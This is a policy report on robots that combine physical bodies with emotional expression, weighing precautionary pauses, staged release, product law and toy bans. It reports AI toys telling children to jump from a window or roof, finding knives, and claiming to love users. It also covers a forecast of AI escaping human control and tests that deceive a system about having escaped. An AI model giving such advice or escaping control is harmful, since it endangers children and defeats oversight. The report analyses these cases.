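# Staged release of AI systems with bodies and emotional expression, and the safety analysis needed first

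## Robots that act on the world and show emotion

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts on the physical world through its own sensors and motors. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's text, but when an embodied system moves an arm or a set of wheels, the consequences are immediate. The field grew out of ordinary robotics, and Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) concede in *Embodied AI*, a paper on the risks for policymakers, that the name is partly a marketing device. Still, the technology has changed. A welding arm in a car plant repeats one programmed routine thousands of times, while a robot run by a general AI model takes an instruction in plain language and works out its movements as it goes, in rooms that nobody arranged for it.

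Some of the new robots also display emotion. They smile, frown, make eye contact and offer comfort, and their makers sell them as company for people who live alone. A robot with both a body and a face raises questions about physical injuries, such as the crushed fingers associated with factory robots, as well as the questions about lonely users that chatbots raised. These robots operate in homes and care settings, where no fence separates them from people.

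### How a current robot works

Most current designs split the work into layers that run at different speeds. A language model at the top interprets the request and breaks it into steps. Below it, a vision-language-action model turns camera images and the current step into movements. A fast controller at the bottom drives the joints and keeps the robot upright. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), a test of language models in charge of a robot, calls the top layer the orchestrator and the middle one the executor.

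The middle layer, a vision-language-action model, is the least familiar. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small fragment of text. A vision-language-action model applies the same method to movement. Perlo and colleagues explain that it treats control as the prediction of the next token in a mixed stream of images and words. It outputs a gripper position or a set of joint angles, which the lower layer turns into motor commands.

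*Introducing Helix 02*, from the American humanoid maker Figure, describes three control systems that run at different speeds. "System 2" reasons slowly about goals, "System 1" sets targets for every joint in the body 200 times a second, and "System 0" handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. In a company demonstration described in The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher without human help, performing 61 consecutive actions in four minutes, or about one every four seconds. At the stated rates, the robot would have set joint targets about 48,000 times and run its balance controller 240,000 times in those four minutes, so a person watching could stop it but could not review what it was doing.

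At one point the robot closed a drawer with its hip because its hands were full. A single learned system controls its whole body, whereas older humanoids used separate programs for walking and grasping. This makes the robot more flexible, but there is no written rule for closing drawers that someone could read to find out when it will go wrong.

The planner in a robot is often weaker than the best models available. Sharrock and colleagues noted in 2025 that robot companies used much smaller models, partly to reduce delay. Figure's planner, for example, had 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Designs also vary between companies, and some derive movements from models that first learned to generate video.

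*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed the evidence on household robots task by task in February 2026. It judged laundry folding and bedroom tidying closest to real use, and cooking much further off. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans, and its robots could work in homes that were not in their training data. Robots did best where the surroundings were controlled or forgiving, and a home is neither. These figures are probably out of date already, because the field moves quickly. *Embodied AI* (MERICS, 2026), a German research institute's study of the Chinese industry, cautions that many of the humanoids that dance and kickbox in company videos follow a preset program or a human operator.

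### Four things that "emotional AI" can mean

Emotion in an AI system can refer to at least four abilities. The system may recognise a user's emotion, by estimating from a face or voice that the person is upset. It may express emotion through its own face, voice, words, posture or touch, which this report calls expressed affect, whatever lies behind the display. It may have a functional emotion, meaning an internal state that represents an emotion concept and changes what the system does. The fourth ability is felt affect, meaning emotion that the system consciously experiences. Whether any machine has this ability is an open question.

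Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Emotion*, a survey of the field, similarly distinguish recognizing and displaying emotion from having internal emotion-like states. They add that such a state does not imply that the system feels anything as a human would. They also see early signs of such states in existing systems. Four robots show how easily a machine can have emotion in one of these senses but not another.

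The first robot, a TurtleBot 4, is a small wheeled machine on a base from iRobot, the company that makes the Roomba vacuum. Sharrock and colleagues put language models in charge of it. During early setup, the battery ran low and the charging dock malfunctioned. Claude Sonnet 3.5, the Anthropic model then in control, kept failing to dock, and its output grew into pages of mock crisis, including an announcement that the system had "achieved consciousness and chosen chaos", a therapy session for docking anxiety, and the lyrics of a musical.

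The robot's words count as expressed affect even though they were in a log, but the episode involves no emotion recognition. Whether a functional emotion lay behind the words cannot be determined from the transcript, because a model imitating comic fiction about robots would write the same thing, and this one borrowed a famous line from the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Finding out would require examining the model's internals or showing that some internal state changed the robot's behavior. The researchers could not reproduce the episode in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capitals and emojis after each failed attempt.

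The iCub is a child-sized research humanoid. Li and colleagues describe iCubs with battery sensors that grow more cautious as power drains, cutting back some movements to save energy, though no programmer labelled this behaviour as anxiety. The iCubs therefore showed something like anxiety without putting it into words, whereas the other robot expressed anxiety about its low battery in words, with no proven state behind them.

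PARO, a Japanese therapy robot in the shape of a baby harp seal, is a simpler case. Care homes use it mainly with people who have dementia. When someone strokes it or talks to it, it moves its head and flippers, blinks and cries like a seal pup. Its emotional abilities are almost entirely limited to this expressed affect. It reacts to touch and sound, but detecting touch doesn't involve estimating whether the person is sad. Its software may well store a value that makes it livelier after gentle handling, but a definition of "functional emotion" broad enough to include that would also include many toys.

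The fourth robot is the U1, a full-size humanoid companion with silicone skin from the Chinese company UBTECH. It combines the first two senses, which press coverage tends to confuse. UBTECH (2026) claims that the robot's language model *recognises* more than 20 emotional states with over 90% accuracy. According to The Free Press Journal's *This Newly Launched Humanoid Robot Doubles Up As A Personal Companion*, the system uses facial expressions, tone of voice and speaking patterns, and shifts to supportive talk when the user seems stressed. Eastern Eye (2026) says the robot both reproduces and recognises more than 20 expressions and states. For display alone, HK01's *全球首款全尺寸超仿生機械人售價¥17萬 主打情感陪伴模樣可定製* (2026), a report from a trade fair in November, gives a figure of about 30 micro-expressions, produced by small drive units under the facial skin.

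The 90% figure comes from the company, which did not explain in its announcement whose faces it tested or how it decided what those people really felt. Even if the figure is accurate, a robot that made one estimate a minute could be wrong up to six times an hour. As for the other two senses, UBTECH advertises an "emotion-driven" model, but that product description is not evidence of a functional emotion, and the company does not claim that the U1 feels anything.

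### Failure mode, hazard and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between three terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. Perlo and colleagues give a household example that can illustrate all three. A humanoid robot puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because its model did not predict that the glass would slide.

A *failure mode* is a specific way in which a system can stop doing what it should. Here, the planner fails to connect the slope with the glass. Other failure modes could cause the same puddle, such as a camera that misses the tilt or a gripper that lets go too early. A hardware check would miss the planner's failure because every joint and sensor works as its maker intended.

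A *hazard* is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as the full glass on the slope or broken glass on a kitchen floor. The surroundings matter as much as the robot does, because broken glass is much more dangerous where a toddler crawls than in an empty flat.

*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. As an invented example, suppose a household robot sets down ten glasses a day and misjudges the surface once in 1,000 times, or three to four times a year. If half of those glasses fall and break, and someone steps on the pieces one time in twenty, the household can expect a cut foot about once in eleven years. Most people would put up with that, but the same robot in 100,000 homes would cause around 9,000 cut feet a year.

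The same terms apply to emotional displays. Suppose the robot smiles warmly and confidently at its owner while the glass is sliding, and the owner, reassured, does not look at the table. The smile is a separate failure mode because it falsely signals that all is well, and it makes the first failure harder to catch. Emotional displays can also cause harm without an accident. A robot that urges a lonely person to stay and talk, night after night, may contribute to emotional dependence, which is reliance on a system for comfort or company that harms the user or is hard for the user to end.

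### What is on sale in late 2026

UBTECH's U1 is the most prominent product that combines a humanoid body with emotional expression. It costs between 119,800 and 990,000 yuan (roughly $17,000 to $137,000), and UBTECH reported 13,361 orders by the launch on June 30, 2026. According to The Standard's *Humanoid AI companions disappoint buyers with limited capabilities*, the company had pledged at least 10,000 deliveries in 2026, but in September its founder cut that to between 1,500 and 2,000. Early customers include two Chinese car-dealership groups and a South Korean robot park. Most versions cannot walk on their own or do chores, and even the top model runs for only two to four hours on a charge.

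Only adults may buy the U1 Pro, the full-size middle model, according to HK01. But UBTECH also plans to donate 100 customised U1s in 2026, through a programme whose intended recipients include older people living alone and children growing up apart from their parents. The donated robots are meant to copy a particular person's face and voice.

Companion toys cost less. In November 2026 the Chinese robot maker Unitree and a partner showed UNI-DOGGIE, a robot dog that chats, dances and follows its owner without a leash. Global Times' *Unitree’s first consumer-grade robotic dog priced at 43,900 yuan* (2026) lists home companionship and parent-child interaction among its uses, and reports an order for 1,000 units on launch day. The dog weighs about 19 kilograms, as much as a typical five-year-old, and moves at up to two metres a second. Rivière and Denain list Neo, a humanoid for housework from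 the company 1X, at $20,000 or $500 a month.

China produced 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, about 90% of the global total, according to MERICS's study. Global Times (2026) reported that output passed 40,000 in the first half of 2026, and that an official at the industry ministry expects more than 100,000 for the full year, nearly eight times the 2025 figure. It also reported that the ministry has proposed an ethics standard that would limit emotional companionship.

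Market researchers count far fewer robots. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts global shipments at just over 22,000 in the same six months, and another firm, Smart Analytics Global, estimates about 19,100. The ministry counts robots made and the researchers count robots shipped, so unsold stock may explain part of the gap. A looser definition of "humanoid" could explain more of it. Few of these robots are in homes yet. According to Counterpoint, entertainment, performance, data collection and research accounted for over 60% of shipments, and factories and warehouses for another 18%, which leaves little more than a fifth for all other uses.

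Most robots on sale are good at either acting on the world or showing emotion, and barely do the other. The U1 sells on its emotional appeal but cannot load a dishwasher, and the robots that can are not sold on emotional appeal. The dispute is largely about what happens as the two kinds of product merge.

### The argument and four answers to it

The central argument is that giving AI systems both bodies and emotional expression before anyone understands how they fail could cause serious harm. A body allows a system's errors to injure people directly, sometimes permanently. Displayed emotion can lead people to trust the system and keep it close, whether or not it feels anything, so they would be less on guard against those errors.

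There are four main approaches to releasing robots that act on the world and show emotion. The first is not to combine a capable body with emotional expression until researchers understand the failure modes. The second is to release such robots in stages, testing them each time before more people are exposed to them. The third relies on product-safety law and experience in use, as with cars and kitchen appliances. The fourth treats emotion-like states as a possible safeguard, on the view that a robot with a working equivalent of fear or concern might behave more carefully around people.

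## The case for holding back until failures are understood

The case for waiting has four premises. Robots can cause permanent injuries. Displays of feeling make people less careful around them. Nobody yet knows all the ways these systems fail. And makers earn more when customers grow attached, so they have little reason to wait voluntarily. Proponents conclude that AI should not yet have a capable body or display emotion, or at least not both at once. They disagree widely about what should wait and for how long.

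### The argument step by step

A company can correct a robot's software after an accident, but that does not undo an injury such as a burned hand. Every robot of one type may also run the same model, so one fault can appear in thousands of homes before the maker receives its first complaint.

Engineers can limit the damage from a robot's blows by making it light and slow, but a weak robot that leaves a tea towel on a hot stove can still burn down a house. Shops sell cars, ladders and kettles even though these also cause permanent injuries. But a ladder fails in a few familiar ways that its user can see coming, while a learned system may act differently after a software update or in an unfamiliar room. Even an ordinary request can cause trouble. *Safety must come before profits in deploying humanoids* (2026), by Park Chul-wan, a South Korean professor of automotive engineering, gives the example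 of "work quickly but safely". A person knows what that means, but a machine receives two conflicting goals and may hesitate, stop or malfunction. Few capable robots are in homes yet, so we cannot tell from accident records how much worse a body makes such errors.

People judge strangers quickly, mostly without noticing, and give more help and trust to those who seem kind. A robot with a warm face and voice can prompt the same response with no kindness behind it. People could then extend that trust to an identical-looking robot under someone else's control. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argues in *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits* (2026) that people cannot help seeing an inner life in a system that imitates empathy well enough.

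In *The Precautionary Approach to AI*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Evan Selinger considers the objection that people may learn to enjoy a robot's affection as they enjoy films, which make them cry without making them try to rescue the characters. He replies that a filmgoer knows roughly what is coming, that Hamlet knows nothing about the audience, and that the play ends, whereas a bot adapts to its user, its maker's motives are hidden, and the conversation can always continue. His points about bots apply at least as well to a robot that stays in the living room. Selinger's reply shows that experience with films is a poor guide to experience with bots, but only studies of people living with such machines could establish that people will fail to adapt.

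Few large, long-term studies have examined how social robots affect their users. The ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, recommended such studies to examine users' attachments, their ability to decide for themselves and their relationships with other people (CNRS Ethics Committee, 2024). The long-term effects were therefore probably still largely unknown.

Critics of waiting can argue that this ignorance is a reason to release, since researchers learn about many failures only from use. A robot in a laboratory does not meet a crawling toddler or a recently widowed man. It is also unclear how much understanding is enough. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, and a rule that demanded complete understanding would keep those drugs off the market.

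Supporters of holding back reply that testers can find some failures with little effort before any customer is exposed. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for children, put more than 600 prompts to five AI toys. Jolyen (2026), in *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years*, reports that all five claimed to love their users and that one took part in a detailed fictional mass shooting. The makers could have run the same test before selling the toys. To settle when a system is ready for release, Park proposes requirements such as sensor accuracy, response speed and reliable emergency stops, along with rules on who pays when a robot halts production. Testing before release works well for failures that appear quickly, but much less well for emotional dependence, since 600 prompts cannot reveal what happens to a child who confides in a toy every day for two years.

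Literary Hub's *On what emotional attachment to robots might mean for the future* illustrates the premise about profit with a hypothetical in which the hero of the film *Her* faces a large bill to get back the AI companion he loves, and would empty his savings to pay it. The article also gives the economist's answer that a company may fairly charge for something people value this much. Makers also have reasons to behave well, because lawsuits and scandals are expensive.

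The problem with the economist's answer is that buyers compare prices before they become attached to a robot. The maker can raise prices afterwards, when switching to a competitor would mean giving up a companion. Selinger expects the most powerful companies to make AI as human-like as they can, because it brings customers back. This is a reason not to let makers alone decide when their robots are ready, though it doesn't show that the robots are dangerous.

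If all four premises are true, permanent injury is a reason to hold back strong bodies, whether or not they show emotion. Misplaced trust and the profit to be made from it are reasons to hold back emotional display, even on a phone. The case against combining them rests on a further claim, that each makes the other worse. The robot that smiles while the glass slides off the table is an example, because its smile leads the owner to stop checking. But if the smile is the problem, the simplest remedy is to remove it, since a robot can load a dishwasher without showing emotion. This remedy would not work for PARO or the U1, because customers are paying mostly for the emotional display.

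### Who would hold back what

The roboticist Matthias Scheutz raised the worry about attachment well before the current generation of robots, in his 2011 chapter *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*. The bond is unidirectional because the owner grows attached to a machine that does not become attached in return. Scheutz also co-wrote a milder paper, *Examining attachment to robots* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2022), which lists risks ranging from poor use of the robot to deception and subconscious influence. It recommends rethinking people's relationships with social robots to keep the possible benefits of attachment and reduce its harms as far as possible.

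Christopher Butler goes much further in his June 2025 essay, *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross*. He calls for an international treaty that would bar AI from having robot bodies or controlling aircraft, ships, road vehicles, power grids or water systems. He regards even the fixed robots in car plants as a possible danger unless humans fully control them.

Butler starts from *AI 2027*, a forecast in which an AI far more intelligent than people escapes their control. He argues that such an AI could do the most harm only if it could also move about the world. He accepts that today's self-driving cars may seem safer than human drivers, but he worries about who would control the fleet later. His argument therefore depends on how likely such an AI is and whether a lack of robots would stop it, not on attachment. An AI that intelligent might pay people to act for it, or trick them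 into doing so. Butler could answer that this would still be slower and easier to interrupt than commanding a million machines.

Suleyman's demands concern what AI systems say about themselves. He writes that developers must "engineer the illusion of consciousness out of our products". A system should keep reminding users that it is not sentient and never claim to suffer or to want a life beyond human control. He would also deny AI agents legal personhood and any part in elections, but he makes no demands about giving AI systems bodies.

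Others would ban any robot that people cannot tell from a human being. The difference would have to be obvious as soon as a physical encounter began, so a small mark on the neck or an honest answer when someone asked would not be enough. They also want heavy regulation of any robot with a human-looking face, voice and gestures. They worry most about copies of real people, which could be used for fraud or replace human company. UBTECH's plan to donate robots with a particular person's face and voice comes close to this, although its stated purpose is charitable.

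Selinger would require developers to justify each human-like feature beyond the minimum that the product needs. They would have to explain what good the feature does and why the risk is acceptable.

These positions differ most clearly on three machines: a faceless humanoid that loads dishwashers, a chatbot that says it is lonely, and the U1. Butler would ban the dishwasher robot and the U1, but nothing on his list covers the chatbot. Suleyman would rewrite the chatbot and leave the dishwasher robot alone. He might let UBTECH sell the U1, but without much of its advertised charm, because he thinks emotional language and a personality designed to win attachment help cause the illusion. The ban on human look-alikes would affect only the U1, and it is the only one of these proposals aimed mainly at the combination of a body and a human manner.

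### The machine's own suffering

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher of mind Thomas Metzinger proposes a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He wants the ban for the sake of the machines. He calls conscious experience in an artificial system, including feelings, "synthetic phenomenology."

Metzinger argues that nobody should risk a large and irrevocable increase in suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines might suffer, and they might one day far outnumber people. There is no good theory of consciousness, and no theory of suffering that applies to all kinds of hardware, so nobody can calculate the risk. He considers it unethical to take a risk of this size that cannot be calculated. His proposed ban would last until 2050, though better evidence could end it sooner or extend it.

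He then sets out four conditions that a system must meet before it can suffer:

- It has conscious experience.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences a bad state as its own.
- It can have negative states, meaning states that it wants to end.
- It experiences those states as simply real and cannot recognise them as representations inside itself. Metzinger calls this transparency, because a person looking through a clean window does not see the glass.

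If engineers block any one of these, the system cannot suffer. Metzinger does not claim that all four together guarantee suffering, but he thinks anyone who built such a system should give its interests moral weight.

Bodies matter here because Metzinger traces the basic sense that an experience is "mine" to a system's sense of being located in a body. A robot with a conscious, transparent model of its own body would identify with any bad state that entered the model, even if the robot were not clever. An iCub that moves less as its battery drains does not meet any of the conditions just by doing so, since nothing shows that the robot is conscious. Metzinger also warns that a machine that cannot escape its own distress might learn faster, and that a company could profit from this.

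*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls the proposal unsound as formulated and argues that it rests on a category error, the mistake of treating one kind of thing as another. Metzinger himself raises the practical difficulty that research to show which machines can suffer might also produce the first one that does. The word "knowingly" is another weakness. When no test exists, a company can easily be certain that its robots feel nothing, and it could then keep building them with a clear conscience.

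Design might offer a way round the ban. Metzinger considers machines that would recognise their own distress as an internal signal, and so keep the useful function of pain without suffering. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) expresses doubt that the function can be separated from the suffering.

Responding to these worries with more testing could wrong the system being tested, a problem Bradley and Saad (2025) raise in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*. They imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain. Her developers confine her, trick her into believing that she has escaped, watch what she does, then erase her memory and adjust her mind until she passes. Each step resembles an ordinary safety technique but would be a grave wrong if done to a person. Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay systems that merit moral consideration until they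 have resolved these problems. They do not rule out ethical testing, but if a robot could suffer, a more thorough safety analysis might harm it more.

Suleyman, by contrast, holds that current systems imitate human accounts of inner life but have none, and he fears that people who think otherwise will demand rights for machines. His remedy and Metzinger's are hard to combine, because if developers train every system to deny that it suffers, its denial is no evidence of whether it does. Little evidence may be lost, since a model that has learned from human writing will talk about suffering whether or not it feels any.

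### The precautionary principle

Most of these proposals rest on the idea that uncertainty about a serious danger is a reason for caution. Lawyers call this the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms. Sunstein (2003) quotes an example of each in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*.

The weak form of the precautionary principle appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment. Under it, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage, but they may still weigh costs. Applied to robots, it would let a regulator limit the grip strength of a home humanoid before anyone had collected injury statistics.

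The strong form of the precautionary principle comes from the Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998. It calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even where the science of cause and effect is incomplete, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity. Under this rule, a robot maker would have to show that its product was safe before selling it. The United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature is even closer to the argument for holding back, because it states that activities should not proceed when their potential adverse effects are not fully understood.

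Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Delay also harms people. An older woman who falls at home may lie on the floor for hours because a robot that could have called for help was not yet on sale. If the principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm, it forbids both selling the robot and keeping it off the market.

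Sunstein thinks people overlook this for psychological reasons. They feel losses more sharply than missed gains, fear new dangers more than familiar ones, and remember vivid events. A robot that crushed a child's hand would be in the news for weeks, while nobody would report the falls that a banned robot might have prevented. He also blames a mistaken belief that nature is basically kind. In this debate, people may similarly assume that human care is safe, although carers are sometimes exhausted and many people have no carer.

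The objection is a serious problem for any rule that robots must wait until someone proves them harmless, but it is less of a problem for a limited pause. Sunstein accepts that spending money to prevent an unlikely disaster can be sensible. He asks regulators to consider the risks on all sides, which defenders of a pause can do.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a care robot would bring its users benefits worth $20 million a year but has a one-in-ten chance of a hidden flaw that would do $500 million of damage before the maker could recall it. The expected damage is $50 million. A one-year pause that was certain to reveal the flaw would cost $20 million in lost benefits and save an average of $50 million. If the pause had only a 30% chance of revealing the flaw, it would save an average of $15 million, which is less than it would cost. A three-year pause would cost $60 million, which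 is more than it would save on average even if it were certain to reveal the flaw.

The value of waiting therefore depends on what people learn in the meantime. The risk of irreversible harm does not by itself justify delay, because the woman on the floor may not recover either. Postponing a launch does keep more options open than selling 100,000 robots and then trying to take them back from owners who have grown fond of them, but defenders of a pause still have to weigh that advantage against the harm done by waiting.

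### Bans on chatbot toys

Two American states have now applied the idea to toys with AI chatbots. State Senator Steve Padilla introduced California's SB 867 in January 2026. It originally covered toys for children under 12, according to Axios' *A California lawmaker looks to ban AI chatbots in toys* (2026), but the final version covers those for children under 16. LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026) records votes of 74 to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate on August 31, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 10.

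The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and expires on January 1, 2031. GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) reproduces the text, which prohibits making or selling any toy that includes a companion chatbot. The law defines a toy as a physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured for use in play by children ...". A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like responses in ordinary language, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. The definition excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to elicit emotions.

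Testing would not exempt a toy from the ban. National Law Review's *California AI Toy Bill Brings Software Behavior Into Product Safety* (2026) explains that content filters, parental controls and time limits would not make a covered toy legal either. The manufacturer would have to change the toy so that it no longer met the ban's definition, for instance by removing its ability to keep up a relationship.

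New York followed on November 24, 2026, with a five-year ban that starts on February 22, 2027. According to ConsumerAffairs' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for five years*, the ban applies to toys for children aged 12 and under, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. The definition focuses on software that imitates a continuing human relationship, for example by remembering past conversations and asking about the child's feelings, so a doll that plays a recorded phrase remains legal.

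The main argument for both laws is that toys reached the shops before safety rules did. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, describes the California ban as a "pause button" while lawmakers write those rules, and cites toys that discussed sex in depth or told children where to find knives and matches. In FOX 5 NY's *Hochul signs 5-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York*, Governor Kathy Hochul describes a test of Miko 3, a small robot that dances and chats. She said that when a researcher told the robot they liked jumping off high things, it suggested a window or the roof. That advice could have killed a child who followed it, even though the robot could not have pushed anyone.

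Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects that the law is too broad, denies children technology that might benefit them and discourages investment. The Toy Association, which represents the industry, opposes moratoriums and favours studying the toys' safety, according to ConsumerAffairs. The complaint about breadth has some merit, because the ban would apply even to toys that never had the faults testers found, or whose makers had fixed them all. Supporters can reply that a toy may pass every test of its language and still encourage dependence, and that nobody yet knows how to certify that it won't.

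California treats chatbots without a toy body differently. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) describes another law in the same package, which requires chatbot operators to assess risks before releasing a product. A company may therefore be able to offer children a chatbot on a phone after an assessment, but not a similar one in a teddy bear. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill that came close to the strong precautionary principle. It would have kept chatbots from under-18s unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or hold sexual conversations.

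The toy bans also do not cover some of the machines that worry people most. A humanoid sold to parents as a household helper would probably fall outside California's law because it is not for play, even if it regularly comforted the children. Unitree's 19-kilogram robot dog is harder to classify, since its advertised uses include home companionship and parent-child interaction. The ban clearly covers a plush bear with a chatbot inside, though the bear is far less able to hurt anyone physically.

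California's four-year ban is meant to allow time for writing better rules, but the act funds no research and sets no standard that future toys would have to meet. Unless the legislature acts first, the ban will end on January 1, 2031, regardless of what anyone has learned by then.

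## The case for releasing in stages

Under staged release, the timing of each step would depend on evidence rather than on a fixed date like the one that ends California's toy ban. A stage is a period of limited exposure, and a gate is the test that a system must pass before its maker exposes more people to it. Supporters share the worry that nobody yet knows all the ways these robots fail. But they think some failures will appear only when people use the robots, so they would let the number of people at risk grow no faster than knowledge of what can go wrong.

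### Why some failures appear only in use

Suppose someone asks a household robot to move a desk lamp, and the lamp's cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot's arm never touches the pitcher, so a collision check finds nothing wrong, but the cord drags the pitcher off the table. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses this invented case to show why homes are so difficult for robots. The robot may have handled lamps and glassware before, but not caught on each other, and nobody can list every such combination in advance. A home also can't be reset when a task fails, so a robot that abandons a task while carrying a full container still has to put it down safely.

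Emotional failures can take longer to appear. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) reports that many care-robot projects see a burst of interest in the first weeks and then a decline. A two-week trial would therefore mostly measure users' reaction to novelty, and it would miss any users who came to rely on the robot more each month.

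Use of a robot can quickly outgrow what testers know about its risks. Suppose a robot has a constant but unknown chance *p* of seriously injuring someone each day. The chance of no such injuries in *N* days of use is about e^(−*pN*), which falls to 5% when *pN* is about 3. So after *N* days without a serious injury, testers can be 95% confident that the daily rate is below about 3/*N*.

If 50 homes use the robot for 180 days without a serious injury, that is 9,000 days of use, and the true rate could still be as high as one serious injury per 3,000 days. At that rate, a single household would have one about every eight years, and 100,000 households would have about 33 a day. Expanding from 50 homes to 500 for the next 180 days could lead to about 30 serious injuries, compared with about six if the release expanded to 100 homes.

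This is a reason to increase exposure in small steps and to count near misses, which are more common than injuries and so reveal problems sooner. The calculation assumes that the new homes and software resemble the old ones. It also works badly for emotional dependence, because 9,000 homes that each keep a robot for one day would provide the same 9,000 days of use but almost no information about attachment.

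### From simulation to general sale

For robots that help older people, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues propose four stages of evaluation: simulation, laboratory trials, pilot studies and long-term deployment. They would track the same core measures throughout, including near misses, false alarms, how long the robot takes to recover from a fault, carers' workload, and how often people mute the robot or opt out. The sequence below divides their pilot stage in two and ends with general sale. Its gates are an extrapolation from their measures and have not been established as a standard.

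| Stage | People exposed | What testers measure | What the gate requires | What sends the system back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nobody | Unsafe actions and responses to emergencies across many virtual homes | Safe behaviour in a fixed set of dangerous situations, including in homes absent from training | A failure at any later stage that the simulator should have shown |
| Closed laboratory | Trained staff | Contact force, stopping distance, spills, recovery from deliberate faults | Working stops and fallbacks under every planned fault | Physical behaviour that differs from the simulation |
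| Supervised volunteers | Consenting adults, with an operator ready to stop the robot | Near misses, operator interventions, how quickly volunteers notice errors | Few interventions, and volunteers who still notice errors | An injury, or volunteers who stop paying attention |
| Limited number of homes | Households, visitors and pets | The core measures over months, plus signs of dependence | A fixed period with no serious injury, and users who can stop easily | A serious injury, growing dependence, or a major software change |
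| General sale | Anyone | Injuries, complaints, returns and long-term use | Continued reporting, since no wider stage follows | A serious pattern of harm, which leads to restricted functions or a recall |

Testers can repeat dangerous events, such as a kitchen fire, as often as they like in simulation. *HomeLoop* (2026), a set of tests in virtual homes, includes a fire task that checks whether the robot has turned off the stove, called for emergency help and told the resident. Even on easy tasks, performance can vary from home to home. Gemma, a Google language model, succeeded in watering the plants in four of the virtual homes, but took between 59 and 140 simulated seconds. In a failed attempt at another task, the robot's vision system missed a mug in a dark office. Such results can justify moving to laboratory tests, but Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues stress that they do not prove reliability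 in the real world. Tests with virtual residents also cannot show whether a real resident would grow attached to the robot.

The laboratory adds real weight, friction and mess. Tsai and colleagues suggest a test with washable paint. A robot wipes up a spill with a dark cloth, an experimenter interrupts it as it rinses the cloth, and someone later asks it to wipe a pale chair. The final scene is the same in every run, but sometimes the robot has checked that the cloth is clean and sometimes its records only list the cleaning as done. The testers then measure how much paint gets on white fabric. A robot that relies on its records would fail, and the same mistake with raw chicken could make someone ill.

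A robot's ability to stop safely also needs testing. Cutting the power to a wheeled vacuum cleaner is safe, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a robot that is balancing or carrying a heavy load may need to brake or move under control before its motors switch off. It recommends checking that monitors, brakes and backup controllers work together during a fault, because parts that pass their own tests may still fail when combined.

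Supervised sessions offer the first chance to measure misplaced trust. Testers could have the robot smile while it sets an empty plastic cup on a slope, then time how long the volunteer takes to notice. Robots are easier to supervise in care homes, which have staff on site and fairly standard rooms, than in private homes, where people may wait a long time between carer visits. However, many care home residents are less able to consent.

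Once the robot lives in a home without an operator, the same measurement can indicate success or harm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues count minutes of use per day as evidence that people accept a robot, but for a companion robot, rising use might also be a sign of dependence. Testers could better distinguish acceptance from dependence by asking what the user has given up to make time for the robot and seeing how the user copes during a planned week without it.

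Software updates make this stage hard to complete. According to *Physical AI*, a release record should tie the exact configuration that testers examined to its operating limits and known hazards. A new control policy, a repair or a different kind of home may make the record invalid. A company that updates its robots every week would never complete a six-month trial of one configuration. Makers could repeat earlier tests only for changes that affect movement or emotional behaviour. But if a robot runs on one large learned model, they may struggle to predict which changes will do so.

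### Staging the body and the emotion separately

If a robot with a strong body and a warm manner injures its owner, investigators may struggle to tell whether its movement, the owner's misplaced trust or a combination of the two caused the injury. Makers could avoid some of this confusion by taking each feature through the stages separately before combining them. This is an inference from how engineers isolate faults. Tsai and colleagues recommend paired tests that change one factor at a time, but they address physical harm and do not propose separate stages for emotional expression.

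A trial could show makers how much risk comes from combining a capable body with emotional expression. In a hypothetical example, researchers give each household one of four versions of a robot and count the errors that owners fail to stop in time, per 1,000 hours of use. The version with a weak body and a plain manner has one such error, and adding emotional expression raises this to two. The version with a capable body and a plain manner has six. If the effects added up, a capable robot that shows emotion would have seven. If it has 12, the extra five come from the combination.

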